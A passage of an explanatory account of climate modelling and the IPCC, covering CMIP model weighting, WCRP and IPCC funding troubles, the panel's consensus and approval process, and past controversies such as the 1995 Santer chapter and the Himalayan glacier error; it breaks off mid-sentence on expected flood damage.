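With 25 unrelated models, ρ is zero and the error of the average is 0.2σ, one-fifth that of a single model. If ρ is 0.3, the error of the average is 0.57σ, and adding another 975 models reduces it only to 0.55σ. The real archive is closer to the second case because many groups share code, as the descendants of the UCLA model do. A plain average also gives four times as much weight to a laboratory that submits four versions of its model.

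Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2017. Each model's weight is proportional to

exp(−D² / a²) / [1 + Σ exp(−S² / b²)]

where D is the model's distance from the observations, S is its distance from each of the other models in turn, and a and b determine how strict the test is. Two identical models that resemble no others would each receive half a vote. Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied the method to the sixth phase in 2020. For a scenario with very high emissions, it lowered the average warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 to 3.7 °C. The choice of observations matters, though, because a model's errors in haze and sensitivity can offset each other.

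Weighting the models cannot remove a mistake they all make. Through several phases, most models have produced a false second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific. Most have also simulated warming in the eastern tropical Pacific for recent decades, while observers recorded little warming or even cooling there. Natural variation may explain some of the mismatch. If the models are wrong about the pattern of warming, they may also be wrong about rainfall far away, because that region influences weather around the world. Only measurements can reveal an error that the models share, and the TOGA buoys take measurements in the part of the ocean where this error matters most.

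### The work of taking part

Modellers have long complained that standard runs take time they could spend improving their models. Before the main runs begin, a group must let its model settle, check it, convert the output and document every component. Computing time is also limited. A report to DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, warned that the country's work for the seventh phase would use up its 2025 allocation before the end of the year. The groups gain comparisons they could not make alone, but outsiders write many of the papers. CMIP asks users to cite each group's dataset, which gives its makers at least some credit.

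For the seventh phase, the organisers separated the experiments the IPCC needs from the rest. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes an "assessment fast track", a small subset of the experiments. Some 40 specialist projects can proceed at their own pace. In the fast track, the organisers also ask groups to run the highest scenario and a very low one first, so that researchers who study regional climates, ice sheets or the effects on people can start early. In May 2026 the organisers expected the first data that summer, but governments had not agreed when the IPCC's reports would appear, so the modellers' deadline might change.

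CMIP's leaders also want to turn part of this work into a regular service. *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)* (Dunne, 2026) sets out plans to update the data on past emissions, sunlight and volcanoes every year and to produce new projections every five years. That would spare groups the rush before each IPCC report, but it needs sponsors who will pay for routine work. At the time, WCRP had no formal agreement with the network that stores the archive.

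### Reorganisation and lost money, 2025 to 2026

WCRP now has six permanent core projects, on subjects such as the oceans and ice, and six shorter "lighthouse activities" on newer questions. CMIP belongs to the core project on modelling and observations. The scientific committee is planning a new strategy for 2029 onwards and wants to merge or close some activities, but this is proving difficult. When members of a lighthouse activity on local climate risks discussed closing it, people in its newer regional groups were disappointed because their work had only just begun.

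The committee had little choice but to save money. In 2025 it planned for the worst case, in which the American grant disappeared, WMO gave less and income fell to 381,000 francs. Projects had asked for about 1.24 million francs, and even after drawing on reserves the committee could fund only 38 percent of that. Most core projects were to receive around 40,000 francs each and most lighthouse activities 15,000. At its April 2026 session, held online to save money, the committee confirmed that the American grant had gone and warned that reserves could not fill as much of the gap in 2027 (WCRP, 2026).

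The committee has since looked for help from foundations, banks and more governments, and New Zealand has contributed. Private donors could influence the programme, so WMO must first vet each one, a process some of WCRP's scientists find too slow. WMO has money troubles too, and its *Second Quarter 2026 Report on the Financial Situation* (2026) showed that members still owed 43 percent of that year's dues.

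CMIP is less vulnerable to the loss of a single grant, because national centres pay for the models and the European Space Agency has hosted CMIP's project office since 2022. But NCAR, NOAA's laboratory in Princeton and the comparison programme at Livermore all depend on the US federal budget. If that budget shrinks far enough, the remaining groups will still be able to run the same experiments, but they will have fewer independent models to compare.

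## How the IPCC was set up and how it reaches agreement

WCRP's committees could tell scientists what to study next but had no mandate to explain the results to governments. WMO and UNEP gave that job to the IPCC. In December 1988 the UN General Assembly asked the new panel for "internationally coordinated scientific assessments" of climate change and its effects, and for realistic responses (Keating 2026, *Q&A*). In an assessment, appointed experts judge what the published research shows, to inform decision-makers.

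### A panel of governments

American officials had wanted governments in charge of the panel, some because they hoped for a climate treaty and others because they feared what independent scientists might say. The decision rule turned out to be just as important. When delegates met to settle procedure, American lobbyists with ties to fossil fuel companies openly advised Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and other oil states, according to the American Institute of Physics. The resulting rule let the panel issue a report only if every participating government accepted the wording, whereas parties to the Montreal Protocol could decide some matters by a two-thirds majority.

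The American Institute of Physics calls this consensus rule an intentional recipe for paralysis. The intention is hard to establish, because many other international bodies also work by consensus. The rule did not paralyse the panel at first. Most delegates were scientists, often from national weather services, and their colleagues expected them to give a credible reason for any objection.

The IPCC's process for reaching agreement faced its first test in 1990. About 170 scientists had spent the previous year drafting statements in a dozen workshops, and they agreed on the main questions more easily than they had expected. Government delegates found it harder to agree, with small island states pressing for strong language and oil producers and industry lobbyists for weak language. The American Institute of Physics reports that the delegates avoided complete deadlock only by accepting the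 scientists' summaries as they stood.

Bert Bolin chaired the panel from 1988 to 1997. He had already guided GARP through years of committee work, and he came from a neutral country. Granado Torres (2025), in *Scientific expertise in early international negotiations on climate change*, argues that he acted as a mediator and defended the panel's credibility against its critics. For political leaders, he prepared careful speeches that suggested feasible action without overwhelming them. Speeches worked less well with industry, so he took advisory positions there, according to AIP's summary of the research. In 1992 he wrote that the panel never recommended what should be done and only described the likely consequences of acting or not acting. This restraint made it easier for governments that disagreed about policy to keep participating.

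### The parts of the panel

The IPCC's 195 member governments usually meet in plenary twice a year to approve outlines, budgets and reports. For each assessment cycle they elect a bureau of 34 experts, drawn from every region, which includes the chair and the leaders of the three working groups. Working Group I assesses the physical science, Working Group II assesses the effects of climate change and how people can adapt, and Working Group III assesses ways to limit emissions. A separate task force develops methods for countries to count their emissions. WMO hosts a small permanent secretariat in Geneva.

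Each working group also has a technical support unit, a small paid staff that a co-chair's government usually funds. These staff do more than the IPCC's formal rules suggest. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* describes a member of one unit who scheduled the third assessment, ran meetings, supported the chair and helped to write the technical summary, while "making sure the science is ok".

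IPCC authors are volunteers. Many give hundreds of hours to a report, time that their universities and laboratories in effect donate. Outsiders could not watch them at work until the panel admitted a team of social scientists to the sixth assessment. The team attended twelve author meetings over five years and conducted more than 200 interviews. In *Inside the IPCC*, O’Reilly, Vardy and colleagues (2024) argue that the panel deliberately puts people with different biases in the same chapter team and relies on them to reach agreement through debate. They also found that authors borrow habits from diplomacy, such as choosing phrases that sound neutral.

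### One report from outline to approval

The Working Group I report of 2021 took a little over four years. Experts drafted an outline at a scoping meeting in Addis Ababa in May 2017, and the plenary approved it that September. Governments therefore had a say in which questions the report would address before the writing began.

Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors. They put forward 2,858 people for the three working groups, and the bureau chose 721 in early 2018. Working Group I ended up with 234 authors. Coordinating lead authors ran each chapter, lead authors wrote it, and review editors checked that the team dealt properly with criticism. Authors could ask other specialists to contribute a few paragraphs or a figure.

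The authors wrote several drafts and put them through three rounds of review:

| Draft | Review period | Who commented | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Spring 2019 | Experts | 23,462 |
| Second draft | Spring 2020 | Experts and governments | 51,387 |
| Final draft | May and June 2021 | Governments | 3,158 |

Anyone who declared relevant expertise could register as a reviewer, including critics of the panel. The authors had to answer each comment in writing, and the IPCC later published the comments with the replies. The 78,007 comments averaged about 333 per author. Many were small corrections or repeated one another, so the total is better evidence of how open the review was than of how much it improved the report.

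The last step was line-by-line approval, in which government delegates and authors agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. They met online from 26 July to 6 August 2021 because of the pandemic. In these sessions, the co-chairs display a sentence on a screen and invite comments. Delegates can ask for a clearer word, a missing caveat or a different emphasis, and the authors check each proposal against the chapters. If a disagreement continues, a few delegates and authors withdraw to work out a compromise. When nobody objects, the chair brings down the gavel and moves to the next sentence. Governments accept the much longer underlying report without debating each line.

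### One sentence in Brussels

In April 2007, delegates met in Brussels to approve the Working Group II summary. According to press reports at the time, the authors' draft expressed "very high confidence" that regional climate changes were affecting many natural systems, which on the scale then in use meant at least a nine in ten chance of being right. The authors had collected more than 29,000 series of observations from 75 studies, on subjects such as melting glaciers and flowering dates. More than 89 percent of the changes were in the direction expected from warming.

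China and Saudi Arabia wanted to lower the rating to "high confidence", or about eight chances in ten. The authors refused, because the rating expressed their judgment of the evidence and the delegates had not shown that it was wrong. Cynthia Rosenzweig, a NASA scientist who had helped lead the chapter, protested and walked out. The session eventually agreed to drop the rating. In the approved sentence, evidence from all continents and most oceans "shows that many natural systems are being affected".

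The delegates had removed the authors' confidence rating but could not make the authors endorse a lower one. The new sentence may even sound stronger than the draft to an ordinary reader, though it no longer shows how sure the authors were. "Very high confidence" remained a few lines later, in a narrower statement about plants and animals on land.

Governments have had more success removing material about their own responsibilities. In Berlin in 2014, they cut figures from the Working Group III summary that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the underlying report, where far fewer officials would see them.

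A government that still disagrees can ask the panel to record its view, but De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, note that delegates rarely use the option of a formal minority report. They also review the case against seeking consensus at all. Pressure to agree can hide disagreement among experts, and some scholars would prefer the authors to vote or publish the spread of their opinions. This would probably give readers a better picture of the science, but it would also let each government choose the experts it liked best, which a common text is supposed to prevent.

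### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors use two scales to express how sure they are. One scale, confidence, has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level by considering how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree. In 2021, for example, they had high confidence that there was more carbon dioxide in the air in 2019 than at any time in at least two million years. Since 2010 the confidence levels have had no percentages attached.

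Likelihood is a probability, and authors use it when they can support a number with statistics, models or formal expert judgment:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

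In 2021, for example, the IPCC gave 2.5 to 4 °C as the "likely" range for climate sensitivity. Its "very likely" range was wider, at 2 to 5 °C, to be more certain of including the true value.

Readers often misunderstand these terms. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues found that people tended to take "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent, even when they could look up the definition. Printing the numbers beside the words helped.

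The scales also let authors agree to publish a dangerous possibility that they cannot rule out, without agreeing that it will happen. The 2021 report projected that the sea would likely rise by 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added, with low confidence, that the rise might be nearly 2 metres if the ice sheets behaved in ways that are still poorly understood.

### The finding on human influence

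One finding appears in every assessment, so it offers a fair measure of what the process has delivered:

| Year | What the authors concluded about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The warming so far was about as large as models predicted, but natural variation could also explain it |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years |
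| 2007 | Greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the warming since about 1950 |
| 2013 | Human influence was extremely likely to have been the dominant cause of that warming |
| 2021 | It was "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the air, ocean and land |

The 1990 report predicted that clear evidence would take another decade or more, which was a good forecast. The largest chance of error that the reports' wording allowed fell from 34 percent in 2001 to 5 percent in 2013. The statements are not strictly comparable, because the later ones cover a different period and the last two refer to all human influence, including the cooling effect of haze. The 2021 report also estimated that people had warmed the Earth's surface by about 1.07 °C since the late 19th century, which was almost exactly the total warming over that period.

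Much of the growing certainty came from the several additional years of warming that each report could draw on. Better models and longer ocean records also helped. The IPCC added a common judgment that nearly all governments had accepted, and it never had to retreat from an earlier version. But the panel moved slowly, taking until 1995 to endorse even a cautious form of James Hansen's 1988 testimony to the US Senate.

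### From reports to treaties

The panel prepared its first report for the Second World Climate Conference in November 1990. The conference called for action, and the General Assembly then opened negotiations on a treaty. More than 150 states signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. A historian of the negotiations, quoted by the American Institute of Physics, found it remarkable that they succeeded at all. He gave much of the credit to the Working Group I report, which had "seized the intellectual high ground" and made it harder for the United States to cite uncertainty as a reason for delay.

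The report had less effect on what governments promised. George H. W. Bush's administration refused binding targets and timetables, and the treaty did not include any. Its signatories agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the term. Defining it was up to governments, because scientists could estimate the damage from a given amount of warming but could not decide how much was too much.

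They gave a partial answer in the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Keating notes that analysts have credited the fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, with informing this goal. IPCC authors had also answered negotiators' questions in a series of formal sessions before the Paris meeting. The assessment probably informed the goal rather than originated it, since governments had already adopted the 2 °C limit in 2010 and small island states had campaigned for 1.5 °C for years.

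After Paris, governments asked the panel what meeting the lower limit would require. The panel replied in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall about 45 percent below their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Many governments and companies then adopted mid-century net-zero targets, but global emissions kept rising.

### Too many papers to read

The panel completed its assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The gap between them has grown from five years to nine, partly because the panel now produces special reports in between and partly because the pandemic delayed the sixth assessment. Because the cycle is long, some of the evidence is old by the time governments use it. The 2021 Working Group I report could cite only papers that journals had accepted by the end of January 2021. Findings accepted after that have to wait for the seventh assessment,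 in 2028 at the earliest, unless a special report covers them.

Climate research has grown much faster than the panel. The first assessment cited about 60 percent of the papers then available on climate change, while the sixth cited only about 15 percent. The three main reports of the sixth assessment had more than 66,000 references in total. If that was 15 percent, there were more than 400,000 papers to consider.

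The authors don't need to cite everything, because many papers repeat earlier results or concern a single place, and a good review article can stand in for hundreds of studies. But when authors read only a small share of the literature, the papers they already know are more likely to be included. Reviewers can point out gaps, though they tend to know the same journals. A larger author team could cover more papers, but more people would have to agree.

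### The seventh assessment, late 2026

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, when the plenary elected the British energy researcher Jim Skea as chair. The bureau chose 664 authors in August 2025, and all three working groups met together for the first time that December. Governments decided in January 2024 that the final synthesis should appear in 2029, but they failed at six meetings in a row to agree when the three main reports should come out, so the authors are writing those without an agreed deadline. After the fourth failure, in Lima in October 2025, Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) described "fraught deliberations" behind closed doors.

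The dispute is over whether all three reports should be ready for the Paris Agreement's second "global stocktake", a review of collective progress that ends at a summit in late 2028 and is meant to guide the next national targets. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them ready by then. Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, names Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya among the countries resisting. They argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific quality, make reviewing the reports less of a burden and let more countries take part.

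At the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed seven proposals to four, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Effects and adaptation | Limiting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
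| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even the fastest schedules would deliver only the physical science report in time for it. The other two reports could still reach ministers before the summit. The complaint about workload is reasonable, since a small government may have only a few people to review thousands of pages. But some countries that want more time also export large amounts of oil or gas, and they would benefit if the stocktake went ahead without a new report on limiting emissions. The available evidence does not show how much each motive matters.

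Because the plenary also needs consensus to pass a budget, the dispute soon threatened the panel's funding. Saudi Arabia had warned of this in March 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Governments fund the panel through voluntary contributions, and its budget is only about $9 million a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. That spring, Skea said he had no "existential angst" about funding. But by June the panel had received just 19 percent of its 2026 budget, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

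The United States, historically the IPCC's largest donor, has left the panel. The Trump administration kept American officials from attending a session in February 2025 and ended NASA's support for the Working Group III technical unit. In January 2026 the president ordered a full withdrawal. American scientists can still take part as individuals, and a group of universities nominated many of them when the government would not. Inside Climate News counted about 50 Americans among the authors and reviewers still working in the spring.

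The Addis Ababa session ended without a timetable or a budget. Skea called this a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. Without a budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have spent even the money it had. Scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the delays (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027. Skea called the situation "existential" and the deal a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks.

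In its press release, the panel was more positive and stressed that work on all the planned reports would continue. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, who called the release "misleading" because the work would continue only "under very difficult conditions". Skea had said in April that all the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. The governments put off the decision again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027.

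## When the IPCC's consensus was challenged

The IPCC's current dispute is about dates and money, but earlier ones were about whether its findings were right. Those earlier disputes test the idea that knowledge becomes more reliable when experts have to agree on it. Some critics of this idea think a body committed to consensus shuts out dissenters and exaggerates the danger. Others think it settles on claims nobody will object to, and so understates the worst that could happen.

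### When agreement is worth something

The philosopher Boaz Miller proposed in 2013 that agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge when they share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence support the same conclusion, and the experts come from varied backgrounds. Mike Hulme summarises these three conditions in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*. The IPCC tries to meet all three, but its authors come from disciplines with very different standards, and it selects them partly by nationality.

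A few experts can also agree by chance. In an experiment published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and his colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether football referees send off dark-skinned players more often. Twenty teams found a clear effect and nine did not. Making such teams reconcile their answers would expose the choices that led them to different results, which is a good argument for a panel. But the panel may hide those choices again when it publishes a single answer.

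The IPCC has also made itself easier to attack by presenting unanimity as the source of its authority. To challenge that authority, a critic needs only one credible scientist who disagrees. By contrast, people accept the decisions of courts and parliaments even when the vote is split.

### Santer and the 1995 chapter

Chapter 8 of the 1995 Working Group I report dealt with whether people had already changed the climate. Its lead author was Benjamin Santer, a Livermore scientist who specialised in statistical tests. In models that included only carbon dioxide, the world warmed by about 1 °C in a century, twice the observed amount. When modellers added the haze from burning coal and oil, the simulated pattern of warming resembled the real one much more closely. According to *The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997), there was still roughly a 10 percent chance that the resemblance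 was random.

Delegates from 96 countries discussed the chapter in Madrid that November. Several, mostly from oil exporters and poorer countries, objected to it, and Kenya's only delegate proposed dropping it. The chair sent the objectors to work out new wording with the authors, which took most of a day. Saudi Arabia, which had led the opposition, sent nobody to these talks. The Kenyan delegate attended and afterwards told the meeting that he was satisfied. Stephen Schneider, who sat next to him and recounted his words from memory, thought this stopped the opposition from spreading.

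The meeting accepted the chapter on the understanding that its authors would revise it. Santer then spent two days going through the comments, according to Physics Today. He explained in an email (Santer, 1996) that he removed a concluding summary, which no other chapter had, and moved about half of its content elsewhere. The full panel accepted the report in Rome in December.

The Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, compared the October draft with the printed version and called the changes "scientific cleansing". On 12 June 1996, *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (Seitz, 1996) brought the charge to a much larger audience in the Wall Street Journal. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". He said that more than 15 sections had changed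 after the scientists accepted the chapter, and that nearly all the changes removed hints of doubt. According to one deleted sentence, none of the studies cited showed "clear evidence" that greenhouse gases had caused the observed changes. Seitz had not contacted Santer or the panel before publishing.

Santer and 40 colleagues replied that the changes answered reviewers' comments, as the rules required. They pointed out that the October draft and the final version reached the same conclusion, and that about a fifth of the chapter still discussed uncertainties. Bert Bolin and the working group's co-chairs added in a second letter that the US government had asked for the chapters to stay open until after Madrid. The newspaper printed Santer's letter without his 40 colleagues' names, and printed less than half of Bolin's. *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996), from the American Meteorological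 Society and UCAR, includes both letters in full.

The rules were less clear than either side claimed, since Edwards and Schneider found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after acceptance. Schneider had signed Santer's letter, so he was not neutral, but this finding partly counts against his own side. *Nature* thought the accusations were politically motivated and generally false, but it saw a possible "subtle shift" towards the report's conclusions. That seems fair, because Santer kept the uncertainties but removed some of the most quotable statements of doubt. Later assessments have confirmed the chapter's conclusion, so the episode is poor evidence that consensus leads scientists to exaggerate.

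The challenge showed that informal habits that work among scientists are hard to defend in public. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), authors may change an accepted chapter only to correct its language or make it consistent with the summary for policymakers, and they must list the changes in writing. The physicist Fred Singer asked in 1996 why a report should conform to its summary, when one would expect the reverse, and his question still applies to this rule.

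### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In its 2007 report, Working Group II called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high". In the next sentence, it projected that they would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year, a loss of only 80 percent. The glaciers actually cover about 33,000 square kilometres.

Yale Climate Connections (2010) traced the mistake. The Russian glaciologist V. M. Kotlyakov had written that all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions might shrink by that amount by 2350. In 1999 the Indian magazine *Down to Earth* printed the year as 2035 and applied the figure to the Himalaya. The IPCC seems to have copied the magazine's text and one of its tables. The best evidence is that both tables contain the same arithmetic error. One glacier had retreated 2,840 metres in 121 years, or about 23 metres a year,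 but both tables divide by 21 and get 135. The IPCC cited a report by the conservation group WWF instead of the magazine, but the WWF report gives the correct rate.

The error could be detected without finding the magazine. Graham Cogley and three other scientists later calculated that, for the prediction to come true, the glaciers would have had to lose ice about 25 times as fast as in previous decades. The drafts of the Asia chapter attracted 1,553 review comments, and some reviewers noticed problems. One pointed out that the text said the glaciers would disappear, then said 100,000 square kilometres of them would remain. The authors replied, "Missed to clarify this one", and changed nothing. Another reviewer recommended papers showing that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the authors answered that they could not get hold of them. The authors said in eight replies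 that they had revised the text, but in five of those cases they had not. The Austrian glaciologist Georg Kaser says he also warned the panel in 2006.

The Indian government objected to a "very drastic conclusion" about the glaciers in the draft summary for policymakers, and the authors removed the material, so the false date never reached the text that governments approved line by line. But it stayed in the chapter for almost three years, until the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates".

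Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate counted only one or two genuine errors in the whole 2007 assessment. The other well-known error was its claim that 55 percent of the Netherlands lies below sea level. The correct figure is 26 percent, and a Dutch government agency had supplied the wrong one.

### The review of 2010

The United Nations and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The council's twelve reviewers included Syukuro Manabe. Their report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), concluded that the process was sound overall but that IPCC authors had not always followed the rules. This was a greater risk for Working Group II than for Working Group I, because Working Group II relied more on sources that no journal had reviewed. In the 2001 assessment, journal articles made up 84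 percent of Working Group I's references and 59 percent of Working Group II's.

The reviewers found a more widespread fault in how Working Group II expressed confidence. Relying on a few unpublished studies, its summary gave "high confidence" to a statement that crop yields in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020. The words "up to" also made the statement almost impossible to disprove. Many of the summary's 71 conclusions about future effects did not specify a date or an amount of warming. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had separately found that the summary emphasized harmful effects more than the full report did, and that governments had agreed to this emphasis. Critics who accused the panel of exaggeration had a better case here than they did against Santer.

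The InterAcademy Council recommended that

- review editors summarise the most serious comments and make sure authors answer them,
- authors mark sources that no journal has reviewed, and refuse some kinds altogether,
- authors record how they considered competing views and chose their confidence ratings, and
- authors give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes.

The panel revised its procedures in 2011. It now has a formal protocol for correcting errors, and under its rules authors should describe controversial views, particularly those that matter for policy. But the reviewers had also warned that review could not be truly independent while the people in charge of a report chose its review editors. Under the 2013 procedures, each working group's bureau still chose them, and one editor for each chapter was normally a bureau member.

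### The missing ice

Also in 2007, Working Group I projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s. It stated in a note that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Ice sheets lose ice mainly through surface melting and through glaciers sliding into the sea. Existing models could estimate melting reasonably well but could not reproduce sudden increases in sliding. Observers had just seen several such increases, including one in Antarctica, where glaciers sped up within months after the Larsen B ice shelf in front of them broke up in 2002.

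The authors acknowledged the gap, writing that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 cm higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that they could not rule out larger values. But the range was easier to quote than these caveats, and its top was lower than the 88 cm in the 2001 report, so some newspapers told their readers that the panel had become less worried about sea level rise.

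James Hansen argued that the need for consensus had led IPCC authors to discount uncertain new work on ice sheets, and called this "scientific reticence". Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues wrote in *Science* that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than they needed agreement. Leaving out a number that nobody can calculate is defensible in a journal article, but in advice to people who build sea walls it has much the same effect as an estimate of zero. IPCC authors could easily agree that fast ice flow was poorly understood, but any figure for it would have been open to attack.

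By 2013 ice models had improved, and the panel included an estimate of ice flow. For very high emissions, its likely range for sea level rise by 2100 was 52 to 98 cm.

### Five scientists for the Department of Energy

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five scientists known for disagreeing with the mainstream to write a report on greenhouse gases. They were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. Shortly before, the White House had dismissed more than 400 scientists who were working on the next National Climate Assessment. The five met at least 18 times in secret, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump DOE's Climate Skepticism Effort Violated Federal Law, Judge Rules*.

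Their "critical review" of how emissions affect the American climate came out in July. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that models exaggerate the warming, that most kinds of extreme weather in the United States show no long-term trend, and that extra carbon dioxide helps crops. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the report that month when it proposed to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases.

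More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, responded with a review of over 400 pages. They accused the five of selecting evidence and misrepresenting the papers they cited. Santer, whose work the report cited, said the report contradicted his findings. In September the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger.

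Two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, had meanwhile sued. American law requires government advisory committees to have balanced membership and hold public meetings, as S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025) explains. Wright disbanded his group in September, but the case continued. The government eventually stopped contesting the claim and released the group's records. On 30 January 2026 the court declared that the law had applied to the group, according to the Climate Litigation Database. It did not judge the science or order anyone to withdraw the report. The EPA repealed the finding in February, arguing mainly that Congress had never given it the power to regulate these gases.

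The five could say that the usual process had failed people like them. Christy had told the InterAcademy Council in 2010 that chapters do not always cite views their lead authors reject, and the council took the complaint seriously. But he had also taken part in the 1995 assessment, including the meeting where Santer defended his results for hours before dozens of scientists. The 2025 report faced no comparable questioning before the EPA used it. The five also already agreed on the main points, so they fell well short of Miller's condition about varied backgrounds.

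### What happened to the projections

The two criticisms make opposite predictions about the panel's errors, so its record can help to decide between them. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and his colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, including those in the first four IPCC assessments. Ten were consistent with what happened. The number rose to 14 once they allowed for emissions and other influences that had differed from the modellers' assumptions. (Hausfather complained that the Energy Department's five authors had taken one figure from this work to cast doubt on the models and ignored its main finding.)

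In 2007, Julienne Stroeve and colleagues compared observed Arctic sea ice with the models used for that year's IPCC report. In 2012, Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues checked recent sea level projections against observations, and in 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues did the same for the sea level projections in the 1995 assessment.

| Subject | Projected or simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
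| Warming after 1990, from the first assessment | About 0.3 °C a decade | About 0.2 °C a decade |
| Sea level, 1993–2011 | 2.0 mm a year | 3.2 mm a year |
| Sea level over about 30 years, from the 1995 assessment | Almost 8 cm | About 9 cm |
| Loss of September Arctic sea ice, 1953–2006 | 2.5 percent a decade | 7.8 percent a decade |

The panel's temperature projections show no consistent bias. Its clearest overestimate came in 1990, mainly because greenhouse gases went on to increase more slowly than its main scenario assumed. But the panel has underestimated ice loss. Its 1995 sea level projection was good partly by luck, because it underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm and other errors offset most of that. Natural variation explains some of the gap between projected and observed Arctic ice loss, but probably not all.

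Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in 2013 that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". A researcher who raises a false alarm loses more respect than one who misses a danger, and the need for everyone's agreement may strengthen this habit in a group. Their argument fits the record on ice much better than it fits Working Group II's 2007 summary, where the problem was too much confidence in weak evidence of harm. Consensus seems to have worked best where there were many independent measurements, as with temperature. Where evidence was scarce, whether a report understated or overstated the danger depended on its authors and their sources.

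None of these studies compares the IPCC with a similar body that did not seek consensus. The ice models would have been poor under any procedure, so the studies cannot separate the effect of consensus from the state of the science.

### Ways to report what experts do not agree on

The simplest proposal is to publish disagreements. The InterAcademy Council suggested that a chapter could list every paper its authors considered and explain why they preferred some to others. Some scholars also want the panel to help dissenters write minority reports. Minority reports would have suited the sea level dispute, in which specialists disagreed about how to treat the same observations. They are riskier where an industry or a government can recruit dissenters, because readers may give a minority report the same weight as the main one.

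Structured expert elicitation reports disagreement in numbers. In one common method, experts first answer test questions to which the organisers know the answers. For each question they give a range that should contain the truth nine times in ten. An expert who answers 20 questions should therefore miss about twice. One who misses ten times is overconfident, and one who gives enormous ranges is not much help. The organisers weight each expert by

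w ∝ C × I

where C measures how well the expert's ranges matched the truth and I measures how narrow they were. They then ask about the real problem and combine the answers using these weights.

Jonathan Bamber and his colleagues used this method with 22 ice sheet specialists in a 2019 study. The specialists' combined judgment was that ice sheets would most likely add about 51 cm to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5 °C, with a 5 percent chance of more than 178 cm. The experts did not have to agree, so no one could veto the high figure. But doing well on questions about known facts does not guarantee good judgment about an ice sheet's future, and most of the specialists had learned from the same models and observations.

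The last proposal is to treat unlikely but severe outcomes separately. A "likely" range in an IPCC report can leave up to a one in three chance that the truth lies outside it. If that chance is split evenly, the sea has about a one in six chance of rising above the top of the range, and nobody would build a flood barrier with those odds. Rare outcomes can also dominate the cost. Suppose a moderate rise does 1 unit of damage and an extreme one does 20. With a 5 percent chance of the extreme rise, the expected damage is

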